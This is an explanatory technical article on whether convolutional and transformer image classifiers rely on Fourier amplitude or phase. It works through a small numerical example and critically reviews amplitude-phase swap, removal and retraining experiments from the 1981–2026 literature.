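# Fourier phase and amplitude in convolutional image classifiers: which cues the networks use, and what this says about texture, shortcuts and robustness

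## How an image divides into amplitude and phase

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "snake" or "teapot". Convolutional neural networks, for years the standard design for this task, learn it from labelled examples. Nobody specifies which properties of a picture they should use, so finding out which ones they do use takes experiments. This matters in practice because a network can score well on familiar test pictures by using a cue that fails when the camera, the weather or the background changes.

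A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). An experimenter can combine the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another and check which picture's label the classifier returns. To people, the mixture usually looks like the picture that supplied the phases. Chen and colleagues argued in 2021 that convolutional networks depend on amplitude far more than people do, and researchers have disputed and refined that claim ever since.

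### The transform

Take a grey picture of N by N pixels and write f(x, y) for the brightness at column x and row y. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform turns these N² brightness values into N² complex numbers, the Fourier coefficients:

F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) · exp(−2πi(ux + vy)/N), summing over all x and y from 0 to N − 1.

The inverse transform rebuilds the picture exactly:

f(x, y) = (1/N²) · Σ F(u, v) · exp(+2πi(ux + vy)/N), summing over all u and v from 0 to N − 1.

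The Fourier transform loses no information. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes it as a change of basis, which writes the same picture as a weighted sum of sinusoids. Textbooks differ on where they put the factor 1/N². For colour pictures, people usually transform the red, green and blue values separately.

Each pair (u, v) stands for one wave, a pattern of light and dark stripes that completes u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it. The pair thus fixes both how fine the stripes are and which way they slant. The coefficient F(u, v) supplies the rest. Like any complex number it has a length and an angle:

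F(u, v) = A(u, v) · exp(i × φ(u, v)).

The length A is the amplitude, which gives the strength of the wave, and the angle φ is the phase, which gives the position of its crests. The amplitudes of all the coefficients form the image's amplitude spectrum (many authors write "magnitude" instead), and their phases form its phase spectrum. Because brightness values are real numbers, F(N − u, N − v) has the same amplitude as F(u, v) and the opposite phase. If an edit to the spectrum breaks this symmetry, the inverse transform returns complex numbers instead of real pixel values.

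Low frequencies are waves with few cycles across the picture, and they carry the broad layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground. High frequencies change within a few pixels and carry fine detail. The finest wave a pixel grid can hold alternates between light and dark at every pixel. At frequency zero, the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so F(0, 0) is the sum of all brightness values, or N² times their mean. Engineers call this the DC term, after direct current.

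In photographs of natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency, so a wave with twice as many cycles has about half the amplitude. This pattern varies little from picture to picture, and Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, conclude that natural images differ from one another mainly in phase. They also explain why phase matters so much for edges. A square wave, which looks like a row of sharp stripes, is a sum of sine waves at 1, 3, 5 and so on cycles, with amplitudes inversely proportional to frequency. A stripe has a sharp border only because all these sine waves rise at the same spot. Shifting each wave slightly at random softens the border without changing the amplitudes.

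### What a shift changes, and what amplitude fixes

Shifting an image s pixels to the right and t pixels down, with pixels pushed off one side re-entering on the other, replaces f(x, y) with f(x − s, y − t). Substituting this into the definition multiplies each coefficient by exp(−2πi(us + vt)/N). This factor has length 1, so the shift changes only the phases, and an image of a cat has the same amplitude spectrum as its shifted copy. Since the shift changes nearly all the phases but the image still shows the same cat, no single phase value can identify the image, which is instead identified by the relationships between the phases of different waves.

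Amplitude determines the image's autocorrelation, which is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the image and a shifted copy of itself, computed for every possible shift. This is equivalent to multiplying each Fourier coefficient by its complex conjugate, which cancels the phase and leaves the squared amplitude, A². The autocorrelation and the squared amplitude spectrum therefore hold the same information. Both describe how closely the brightness of two pixels is related, given the distance and direction between them.

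Other properties of an image, such as whether a contour continues, also depend on the phase. Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000), in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, study one of them, the kurtosis of the pixel values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is high when a few pixels lie far from the mean and most lie close to it. When Thomson et al. equalise all the amplitudes, natural images have positive kurtosis, while the same images with random phases have a kurtosis near zero.

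When a collection of images is translation-invariant, meaning its statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine all pairwise correlations between pixels, and the phases carry only higher-order correlations (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026, *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*). Patches cut from a large piece of cloth are an example. In a set of portraits with the face always in the middle, the statistics vary with position, and phase affects some pairwise correlations too.

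### A worked example with four samples

An image with one row of four pixels, at positions 0 to 3, is enough to show the whole procedure. Signal a = (0, 0, 1, 0) has a single bright pixel at position 2. Signal b = (3, 1, 0, 0) is brightest at position 0, with a dimmer pixel at position 1. With four samples the exponential takes only the values 1, −i, −1 and i, so the coefficients are easy to find by hand. The coefficients of b are, in order, 3 + 1 = 4, 3 − i, 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + i.

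| Frequency | Coefficient of a | Amplitude and phase of a | Coefficient of b | Amplitude and phase of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, at 0° | 4 | 4, at 0° |
| 1 | −1 | 1, at 180° | 3 − i | 3.16, at −18.4° |
| 2 | 1 | 1, at 0° | 2 | 2, at 0° |
| 3 | −1 | 1, at 180° | 3 + i | 3.16, at 18.4° |

Combining the amplitude of b with the phase of a gives the coefficients 4, −3.16, 2 and −3.16. At position 2, the inverse transform adds all four waves at their crests: (4 + 3.16 + 2 + 3.16)/4 = 3.08. At position 0, two of the waves are negative: (4 − 3.16 + 2 − 3.16)/4 = −0.08. At positions 1 and 3, the waves of frequency 1 and 3 cancel, which leaves (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The result is about (−0.08, 0.5, 3.08, 0.5), which peaks at the same position as a.

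The reverse mixture takes its amplitude from a and its phase from b. Its coefficients are 1, 0.95 − 0.32i, 1 and 0.95 + 0.32i, and the inverse transform gives about (0.97, 0.16, 0.03, −0.16). Like b, this signal peaks at position 0, and its second-largest value is at position 1, where b has its weaker pixel.

The first mixture still shares some properties with b, its amplitude donor. It sums to 4, as b does, because its DC term came from b. The two signals look quite different, but they have the same autocorrelation. For shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 places, both b and (−0.08, 0.5, 3.08, 0.5) give 10, 3, 0 and 3, up to rounding. Whether a mixture resembles its phase donor or its amplitude donor therefore depends on which property is compared. The position of the peak follows the phase donor, while mean brightness and overall contrast follow the amplitude donor.

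### What people recognise

Oppenheim and Lim (1981) gave the classic demonstration with real pictures in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*. They exchanged the amplitude spectra of two photographs, and each recombined image looked most like the photograph that had supplied its phase. They did the same with recordings of two spoken sentences, and each result sounded most like the sentence that had supplied its phase. They trace the idea to X-ray crystallography, where Srinivasan reported in 1961 that a map combining the phases of one crystal structure with the amplitudes of another showed the atoms close to their positions in the structure that supplied the phases.

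Oppenheim and Lim also separated amplitude from phase in single pictures. A magnitude-only image keeps the amplitudes and sets every phase to zero, so all waves peak at the same corner. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) had already described the result as a small bright region near the origin on a dark background, with no resemblance to the original. A phase-only image keeps the phases and sets every amplitude to 1. The mixture of a's amplitude with b's phase above is an example, since all of a's amplitudes are 1. A phase-only image looks like an edge drawing of the original under a layer of noise. When Oppenheim and Lim replaced the constant amplitude with an average over five unrelated pictures, the image looked more natural.

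They offer two reasons, but call neither conclusive. First, phase records where things are, as the rule about shifts suggests, and lines and edges are recognisable largely by their position. Second, setting every amplitude to 1 means dividing each coefficient by its own amplitude. Since amplitudes are small at high frequencies, this boosts those frequencies and sharpens edges. A phase-only image therefore lacks the original's amplitude information and also has a frequency balance far from that of any photograph, and a classifier that does badly on it may do so because of that balance.

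The dominance of phase is not a mathematical law either. Oppenheim and Lim construct a signal from a sentence, a strong click and the same sentence reversed, such that all the phases are zero and the phase-only version is just a click. A steadily held vowel also loses its character when only the phase remains, because that character comes from peaks in the amplitude spectrum. They propose that phase suffices when the amplitude spectrum is smooth, without such peaks. Most photographs come close to meeting this condition, but regularly repeating patterns, the visual counterpart of the held vowel, do not.

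One of their mathematical results is that, under broad conditions, an image can be recovered from its phase alone, up to an overall scale factor. In their example, 50 rounds of an iterative procedure restored a picture of 128 by 128 pixels to one visually indistinguishable from the original. The proof requires the image to be zero outside a known frame and, for pictures, it requires the phases of a transform twice as large as the image in each direction. The usual recombination experiment uses a transform of the same size as the picture, so the result does not show that amplitude is redundant there. At that size, amplitudes and phases can vary independently, which makes the swap possible.

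Piotrowski and Campbell (1982), in *A demonstration of the visual importance and flexibility of spatial-frequency amplitude and phase*, investigated how little information human vision needs to recognise common objects. When they swapped amplitude and phase, they got the same result as Oppenheim and Lim. They then quantised the phases, dividing the circle of possible angles into a few equal sectors and moving every phase to the middle of its sector. According to Thomson and colleagues, the pictures remained recognisable even under severe quantisation. Piotrowski and Campbell concluded that a visual system could work efficiently with very few phase relationships.

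Wichmann and colleagues measured this tolerance. They showed observers two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and asked which one contained an animal. They had added a random angle to every phase in both pictures and left the amplitudes unchanged. With random angles of up to 90 degrees in either direction, the observers, 13 in each condition, still answered almost perfectly. With angles of up to 120 degrees, they were right more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Phase noise also lowers the contrast of edges, so the experimenters repeated the task with pictures whose contrast they had reduced to match. Observers did better on those, which indicates that scrambled phases harm recognition by breaking up edges and outlines as well as making them fainter.

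Wichmann and colleagues attribute the result of the swap to the fact that most natural images have similar amplitude spectra, as the 1/f rule describes. If they are right, the image that supplied the amplitudes had little distinctive to contribute, and the swap does not show how people would judge two images whose amplitudes differ sharply. Thomson and colleagues cite studies from the 1990s which imply that the relative weight of amplitude and phase depends on the particular image.

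### What a convolutional classifier computes

A convolutional network passes the picture through a stack of layers. The basic component of each layer is the filter, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network places the filter over each position in the picture, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, and adds up the products. The sums form a new picture, called a feature map, whose values are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer applies many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on labelled pictures.

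If an image wraps around at its edges, a filter multiplies each Fourier coefficient by its own complex number, which is the same for every image. This scales each wave's amplitude and shifts its phase by a set amount, without mixing frequencies.

The mixing comes from the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value in the filter's output with zero. Without it, the network would be nearly useless because of how it computes its class scores. Many convolutional classifiers, including the widely used ResNet-50, end with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean. Yıldırım (2026) observes in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* that this mean is the map's DC term. A last layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these means, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

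The signal a = (0, 0, 1, 0) shows why a ReLU is useful before average pooling. A filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, with wrap-around, returns (0, 0, 1, −1). The mean of this output is zero, as it would be for any input, so pooling at this point would discard all the information in the filter's response. After the ReLU, the map is (0, 0, 1, 0) and its mean is 0.25, which indicates that there is an edge somewhere in the signal.

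Whether such a mean reflects amplitude or phase depends on the step before it. If the network squared the filter's output, the mean would depend only on the amplitude spectrum, because the average square of a signal is a sum of squared amplitudes. The network instead uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a deep network applies it many times, so phase can also affect the mean. How much it does so has to be measured by experiment, because the network's design does not determine it.

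Researchers use three kinds of test to find out whether a classifier relies on amplitude or phase. In a conflict test, they combine the amplitude of one image with the phase of an image from another class and record which class the network predicts. Yıldırım, for example, counts how often the prediction matches the class that supplied the phase, the class that supplied the amplitude, or neither. In a removal test, they destroy one cue, for instance by replacing all phases with random ones, and measure how much accuracy the network loses. In a retraining test, they train a new network on images that contain only one of the cues, which shows what a network can learn from that cue but not what an ordinary network uses. A claim that a classifier "relies on" amplitude or phase means little without knowing which test was used, because the tests measure different things and all use images unlike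 any photograph.

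## The case that classifiers rely on amplitude

A network that classifies photographs well can fail on the same photographs with added noise too faint for people to notice. It can also confidently label a picture of something that is not among its classes. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) proposed that both failures occur because convolutional networks depend on amplitude, whereas people depend on phase.

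Chen and colleagues built on a 2020 report by Wang and colleagues that convolutional networks gain accuracy from high-frequency components that people do not perceive. According to Chen and colleagues, noise and similar damage greatly change the amplitudes of those components but barely change their phases. A network that relies on amplitude would therefore make mistakes where a person would not. An unfamiliar object might also happen to have amplitudes like those of a familiar class, which would explain the network's misplaced confidence in classifying it.

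### The exchanged pictures

The best-known evidence is a conflict test on one pair of photographs. Chen and colleagues combined the phase of a photograph of a revolver with the amplitude of a photograph of a jigsaw puzzle. A person still sees a revolver, but the network labelled the image a jigsaw puzzle.

They show four more pairs, using a network built entirely from convolutional layers. Two pairs come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. One pair is an airplane and a frog, and the other is a cat and a bird. The network labelled the originals correctly, and when they swapped the amplitudes within each pair, the labels swapped too. The other two pairs, a 5 and a 6 and a 2 and a 4, are digits from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. CIFAR-10 has no classes for digits, so every confident answer here is wrong, but the network's confident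 answers still swapped with the amplitudes.

The labels changed in both directions within a pair, so the network cannot simply have given every distorted picture the same default label. The examples show that amplitude can override a visible outline, but not how often it does, because Chen and colleagues report no count of swaps and do not explain how they chose these pairs. If the label followed the amplitude donor in only one swap out of ten, CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures would still supply about a thousand examples to choose from. The comparison with people is also informal, since it rests on earlier studies of human vision and on what a reader can see in the printed pictures.

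### Sixteen ways to rebuild the training pictures

For a more systematic comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on each of sixteen versions of CIFAR-10. They used either the full amplitude spectrum of each picture or only its low, middle or high frequency band, and did the same with the phase spectrum. They then rebuilt the pictures from each of the sixteen combinations.

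Filtering an image to one frequency band sets the amplitude of every wave outside the band to zero, and a wave with zero amplitude has no phase. The experimenters therefore replaced every zero with 1. An image with low-band amplitude and full phase keeps the natural amplitudes of its coarse waves, while all its finer waves have amplitude 1.

Chen and colleagues found that networks did best when amplitude and phase came from the same band, and conclude that a network can learn from both. Accuracy changed more when they removed amplitude than when they removed phase, so they infer that training makes the network rely on amplitude and neglect phase.

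That inference concerns networks trained on ordinary photographs, so a retraining test cannot support it. The replacement value is also a problem, because giving many waves the same strength upsets the frequency balance, as in Oppenheim and Lim's phase-only images. Taken literally, the rule also sets every discarded phase to 1 radian. This breaks the symmetry that keeps pixel values real, and Chen and colleagues do not describe how they turned the resulting complex numbers back into pixels.

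Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that phase is the more useful cue. They trained a ResNet-18 with two output layers on recombined images, one to predict the phase donor's class and the other to predict the amplitude donor's. The final prediction weighted the phase output by λ and the amplitude output by 1 − λ, and accuracy rose with λ. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their view that networks should rely more on phase, but it does not explain why ordinary training, which rewards accuracy, would favour the weaker cue.

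Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, put numbers on a similar comparison. They trained ResNet-50 networks on recombined images and tested them on ordinary ones:

| Training images | Label used in training | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Their own class | 94.1% |
| Recombined | Phase donor's class | 92.7% |
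| Recombined | Amplitude donor's class | 51.7% |
| Recombined | Both donors' classes | 92.3% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10 percent, so a network can learn a good deal from amplitude. This gives some support to the 2021 claim, because a network can rely on a cue only if it carries information about the class. But the phase labels produced a far better classifier, and adding the amplitude labels to them made almost no difference.

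### Noisy and unfamiliar pictures

Chen and colleagues also compared the amplitude spectra directly. They drew 1,000 pictures at random from CIFAR-10 and made a copy of each with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random value to every pixel. They then plotted the high-frequency amplitudes with t-SNE, which represents each picture as a point on a plane and is designed to keep similar pictures close together. The noisy copies were plotted away from the originals, although the noise was invisible.

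Further plots split the frequencies by distance from zero into low (up to 8 cycles), middle (8 to 16) and high (above 16) bands. Noisy pictures differed from the originals in the middle and high bands but not in the low one. The same was true of adversarial pictures, which carry a small change computed to make the network err.

These plots show only amplitudes, but noise also changes phases. Adding noise to a picture adds a complex number to each Fourier coefficient. If a coefficient has amplitude 1 and the noise adds a number of amplitude 1 at a right angle to it, the amplitude grows to 1.41 and the phase shifts by 45 degrees. With the same noise, a coefficient of amplitude 10 grows only to 10.05, and its phase shifts by about 6 degrees. Photographs have small amplitudes at high frequencies, so noise scrambles the phases in the same band where the plots show the amplitudes changing. A network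 that relied on high-frequency phase would therefore also fail on the noisy copies.

The same ambiguity affects an experiment in which a single wave was added to the test pictures, one frequency at a time. A Wide ResNet with standard training tolerated low-frequency waves, but its error rate rose above 80 percent for high-frequency ones. This is good evidence that the network is sensitive to high frequencies, but it does not show whether the errors come from changes in amplitude or in phase, because an added wave generally changes both.

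Chen and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. In t-SNE plots of the amplitudes, the two sets overlapped in every frequency band. They conclude that a network relying on amplitude cannot distinguish images of unfamiliar classes from those it was trained on. But the overlap also casts doubt on their main claim, because amplitudes that do not separate CIFAR-10 from other kinds of object seem unlikely to separate its ten classes well enough for the 93 percent accuracy of a standard ResNet-18. t-SNE reduces hundreds of amplitudes to two coordinates, so it may hide differences that a network can use. The 51.7 percent that Tan and colleagues obtained with amplitude labels suggests that it does, but in that case the overlap is weak evidence that a network would confuse the two datasets.

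### What Chen and colleagues assumed

Chen and colleagues label their two central claims as assumptions. They assume that a convolutional network "without effective training restrictions" tends to capture more of the amplitude spectrum than of the phase spectrum, and that over-dependence on amplitude may explain both networks' sensitivity to common image corruptions and their overconfidence on unfamiliar images.

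From these they draw two corollaries. First, there is some picture for which a small change in amplitude alone prevents the network from predicting reliably. Second, there is some mixture of a familiar picture's amplitude and an unfamiliar picture's phase to which the network will assign the familiar picture's label with high confidence.

Both corollaries claim only that such a picture exists, so a single example could confirm either one. Confirming them would lend little support to the assumptions, which concern what networks tend to do. A network that relied mostly on phase could still have a few pictures on which a change of amplitude changes the decision. Chen and colleagues point to their swapped pictures as verification of the second corollary, but none of those pictures combines the amplitude of a familiar picture with the phase of an unfamiliar one, as the corollary requires. The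 revolver and the jigsaw puzzle are both familiar classes, as are the two members of each CIFAR-10 pair, while the house numbers are all unfamiliar.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason why phase should be the better guide. Each Fourier coefficient compares regions of the picture. Its real part is the weighted brightness where a cosine wave is positive minus that where it is negative, and its imaginary part does the same with a sine wave. The phase depends on the ratio of these two contrasts, so they describe the phase spectrum as containing the templates that divide a picture into regions. But the amplitude comes from the same two contrasts, as the square root of the sum of their squares. Their argument explains how phase encodes structure, but does not show that amplitude would be easier for a network to use.

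### Why averaging could favour amplitude

The design of convolutional networks supplies a possible reason, one that follows from the mathematics and not from any of these experiments. Take a signal x of N samples with Fourier coefficients X(k), and a filter with coefficients W(k). With wrap-around, the filtered signal y has the coefficients W(k)X(k). Now square every value of y and average over all positions. Parseval's theorem, which relates the sum of a signal's squared values to the sum of its squared amplitudes, gives

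mean of y² = (1/N²) · Σ |W(k)|² · |X(k)|², summing over all k from 0 to N − 1.

The right-hand side contains no phase. Each filter measures the signal's strength at the frequencies it passes, so a set of different filters gives a coarse amplitude spectrum. A final layer could classify images from these averages if the classes differ in amplitude. Many networks already end by averaging each feature map, so they could use amplitude as a cue with few other operations.

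In the earlier four-sample example, signal b = (3, 1, 0, 0) and the mixture (−0.08, 0.5, 3.08, 0.5) have the same amplitudes but different phases. A filter that subtracts from each sample its left neighbour turns b into (3, −2, −1, 0) and the mixture into about (−0.58, 0.58, 2.58, −2.58). Squaring and averaging gives 3.5 for both outputs, so the two signals can't be distinguished by this value.

With a ReLU in place of the square, b becomes (3, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 0.75, and the mixture becomes (0, 0.58, 2.58, 0), with a mean of 0.79. The gap is small, but a network also learns a constant, called a bias, which it adds before the ReLU. With a bias of −2.6, only the 3 in b remains above zero and the means become 0.1 and 0, so one filter can distinguish the two signals even though their amplitudes are identical.

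The average after a ReLU can depend on phase because ReLU(y) equals (y + |y|)/2. The mean of y depends only on the DC term, but the mean of |y| depends on how the filter's response spreads over the signal. One tall peak gives a smaller mean of |y| than many moderate values with the same average square, and the phases of the waves determine whether they add up to a tall peak. The amplitude view still holds for this average if the values of y follow a bell curve centred on zero, because their average square then determines the mean of |y|. The positive kurtosis that Thomson and colleagues measured indicates that natural images depart from this case.

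With additional layers, the output can depend on phase even without a ReLU. Squaring y produces a new signal whose mean does not depend on phase, but its other Fourier coefficients contain products of different waves, in which the phases do not cancel. If a network squares the filtered signals, applies the same filter again, and then squares and averages, the result is 29 for b and 20 for the mixture, whereas a single round gave 3.5 for both. Many practical networks also surround a picture with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so the formula holds only approximately even for one layer.

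Ricci and colleagues construct two classes of random signals that the phase-blind design could not tell apart. In one class, they alter the phase at a single frequency and leave all amplitudes unchanged. Averages of squared filter outputs have the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that used only these averages would perform at chance.

### How the claim spread

Within a year, other researchers were citing the assumption as a result. In *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) write that Chen and colleagues "revealed" that convolutional classifiers rely more on amplitude than on phase. They repeat the revolver example and conclude from it that amplitude "generally" determines what such networks predict, but one mixed picture cannot support a general claim. They still use the claim as a premise of their own work, which tests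 a training method that exchanges amplitudes between clean and adversarial pictures.

A year later, in their 2023 paper, the same three researchers made the more careful claim that the predictions of convolutional networks "sometimes rely" on amplitude. The stronger reading has persisted elsewhere. Yıldırım's 2026 paper, which counts the outcomes of swaps across thousands of images, cites Chen and colleagues for the finding that convolutional networks over-rely on amplitude relative to humans.

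## The case that classifiers rely on phase

Chen and colleagues' revolver, which a network classified as a jigsaw puzzle, shows that amplitude can outweigh phase in a conflict test, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, ran more than 150 publicly available classifiers on 5,000 pictures whose phases they had exchanged. The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured how often each classifier gave a mixture the same label as the unaltered picture that supplied its phase.

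Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary photographs followed the phase donor more often. Transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer, generally followed it more often than convolutional networks did. Even the best models reached only about half of human performance.

Garity and colleagues conclude that better models make more use of phase. Their score supports this only in part, because they do not report how often the models followed the amplitude donor. If one model gives 20 percent of the mixtures the phase donor's label and a better model gives 45 percent, the better model may follow amplitude less, or it may only cope better with damaged pictures and so less often name a class that belongs to neither donor. The comparison with people is also loose, because Garity and colleagues describe no test with human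 observers. Oppenheim and Lim's demonstration suggests that people would recognise the phase donor in nearly every mixture, whereas the best models do so in about half.

They also infer that better models use low-frequency phase in particular. But they exchanged the phases of all frequencies at once, and their evidence about low frequencies comes from a separate measure based on heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision.

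### Removing one spectrum at a time

Removal tests avoid the problem of the missing amplitude count, and people can take them too. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave people and three convolutional networks one test that removes amplitude and one that removes phase. On each trial, people saw a grey photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern meant to cut further processing short. They then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair or airplane, so guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. Six people took each test, with 1,120 trials each. The networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) were trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

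The experimenters call their amplitude test power equalisation. They replaced each test picture's amplitude spectrum with the average across all test pictures and left the phases unchanged. Because the average follows the 1/f rule, the pictures have a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, which phase-only images lack. For the phase test, they added random angles to the phases, as Wichmann and colleagues had done. They raised the maximum angle from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30, and at 180 nothing remains of the original phases.

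People did slightly better than the networks on both tests. The two had scored about the same on undistorted grey photographs, so removing a picture's own amplitudes lowered the networks' scores only slightly more than people's. If convolutional networks depended on amplitude far more than people do, as Chen and colleagues would argue three years later, power equalisation should have opened a wide gap. This holds even though natural images have similar amplitude spectra to begin with, because a network that tells classes apart by amplitude can use only the differences between spectra, and the averaging removes all of them.

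The phase test also suggests that classifiers rely on phase. When phase noise distorted the images, ResNet-152 labelled almost all of them "dog" or "bird". All 16 categories were equally common, so a network that gives only two answers is right at most one time in eight. Adding random angles to the phases leaves the amplitudes almost unchanged, so a network that classified images by amplitude should have kept its accuracy.

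Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures with phase noise, and it classified such pictures much more accurately than people did. A convolutional network can therefore learn to classify pictures with disturbed phases, either from the remaining phase information or from the amplitudes. Training on ordinary photographs does not seem to produce this ability.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated both tests with 52 networks and four new observers per test. People named the right category in fewer than 20 percent of trials once the phase noise reached 150 degrees. The best networks now outscored people on both tests. Much of the progress came from larger training sets. Across all 17 kinds of altered picture in the study, a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 55.9 percent,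 while one also trained on 940 million other photographs averaged 67.7 percent. Both have the same convolutional design, so a network's tolerance for such changes depends heavily on its training.

Networks that match people's accuracy may still use phase differently. On both tests, people and networks failed on different pictures, and the more accurate networks' errors were no more like people's than the other networks' errors were. Researchers still use the two tests, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) lists them with the same levels of phase noise.

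### Training on phase alone

The retraining experiments by Tan and colleagues show how much a network can learn without useful amplitudes. The earlier comparison of phase labels with amplitude labels came from this work. In a companion experiment, they kept the correct label and the correct phases throughout and varied only the amplitudes in the training pictures. All the networks were ResNet-50s, trained and tested on CIFAR-10:

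| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | On images with common corruptions | On adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Phase-only (every amplitude set to 1) | 87.2% | 81.5% | 15.2% |
| Recombined (amplitude from a random other image) | 92.7% | 86.5% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary and recombined together | 93.8% | 87.4% | 0.6% |

The common corruptions are noise, blur, weather and compression effects. The adversarial images are computed against the network under test and differ from the originals by at most 8 in each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

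The phase-only network was trained on no ordinary photographs, only on pictures so distorted that Tan and colleagues call them challenging for a person to recognise. It still classified 87.2 percent of ordinary photographs correctly. The network trained on recombined images scored 5.5 points higher, although the amplitudes in its training pictures came from unrelated images and so carried no information about the class. Both kinds of training picture contain the same phases and no useful amplitudes, so missing information about the class can't explain the gap. A likely reason is that setting every amplitude to 1 exaggerates fine detail in the phase-only pictures.

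Phase information alone therefore brings a network within 1.4 points of ordinary training. Like any retraining test, this does not show what an ordinary network uses. But the network that Tan and colleagues trained on amplitude labels reached only 51.7 percent, so an ordinary network that scores 94.1 percent must be using phase too, unless training on amplitude labels misses most of the useful information in amplitude.

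Tan and colleagues argue that the network they trained on both donors' labels was free to use either spectrum, and that its score of 92.3 percent on ordinary pictures shows it still learned the features that generalise, which they believe come mainly from phase. But a network that has to name both donors must use both spectra. In an ordinary test picture, amplitude and phase come from the same class, so the score doesn't show which of them produced the answer.

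A study on face detection gives this case limited support at most. In *The Importance of the Instantaneous Phase for Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sanchez Tapia, Pattichis and colleagues (2022) found that a tiny network learned from phase images but not from the original greyscale ones. This advantage disappeared with a larger network. The study also used "instantaneous phase", a local quantity computed with a bank of filters, which differs from Fourier phase.

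### Grafting phase inside the network

All these tests alter the picture before the network sees it. In a single-author preprint of June 2026, Yıldırım applies Oppenheim and Lim's exchange to the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. For two pictures A and B of different classes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the network up to a chosen layer, and record the values that the layer produces for each.
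2. Build a new set of values that takes the magnitude of each value from A and its phase from B.
3. Put the new set in place of A's values and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Record whether the predicted class is A's, B's or neither.

In most networks the hidden values are real numbers, whose only "phase" is their sign. Suppose a layer produces the values (3, −1, 2) for image A and (−2, 4, 1) for image B. Combining A's magnitudes with B's signs gives (−3, 1, 2). Yıldırım repeated this at every layer with 2,488 pairs of images, taking the signs from each image in turn.

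Of the four networks, ResNet-50 is the standard convolutional one and ViT-B/16 is a widely used transformer. GFNet-Ti filters its hidden values by frequency. PRISM2D, which Yıldırım adapted from an earlier design for sequences, uses complex numbers as its hidden values, so they have a true angle. All four networks choose among the same 100 ImageNet classes, so random guessing gives 1 percent accuracy.

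| Network | What B supplies | Accuracy on unaltered images | Mixtures labelled as B, late in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Signs | About 93% | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | Signs, taken before the ReLU | About 93% | 88% |
| PRISM2D | Complex angles | About 78% | 76% |
| GFNet-Ti | Signs | About 78% | 75% |

These rates are close to the best possible, since a network can't be expected to recognise B from a graft more often than it recognises B itself. The effect appears in the first block of layers in ViT and reaches about 76 percent by layer 2 in PRISM2D, but it stays near zero until the last few blocks in ResNet-50.

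The same exchange on the pixels gave a very different result. When Yıldırım fed recombined pictures to PRISM2D and GFNet, they named the phase donor's class only about 14 percent of the time, whereas a person would see the phase donor in most of these mixtures. Yıldırım concludes that the networks build the phase code themselves rather than taking it from the pixels. The low figure matters more for the dispute about whether classifiers rely on the phase of a picture. It does not show that the two networks rely on amplitude, because many of their other answers may have been classes that belonged to neither picture.

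### What the controls exclude

Yıldırım found that the correlation between the magnitudes of different pictures rises with depth but stays near 0.6, where identical patterns would give 1. If magnitudes late in a network were nearly the same for every picture, putting B's signs on A's magnitudes would just restore B's own values, and the grafts would show little.

Replacing the donor also changed the predicted class. At layer 9 of PRISM2D, 75.9 percent of the mixtures got B's class with B as the donor. When a third picture, C, replaced B, 84.3 percent got C's class and only 2.7 percent got B's. In the matching test on GFNet, 12 percent of the mixtures still got B's class after the replacement, although nothing in them came from B, and Yıldırım does not explain why.

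Two tests compare phase and magnitude by removing the information in each. In the first, Yıldırım kept each picture's phases or signs but replaced its magnitudes with the average over a batch. Accuracy stayed near the usual 78 percent for PRISM2D and GFNet and above 90 percent for ViT. In the second, randomising the phases cut accuracy from about 78 to about 2 percent.

Setting every magnitude to 1 also keeps all the phases, but according to Yıldırım it reduced accuracy to chance. The later layers evidently still need magnitudes in roughly their usual pattern, even if that pattern is an average over other pictures. Oppenheim and Lim's phase-only pictures were likewise better with average amplitudes.

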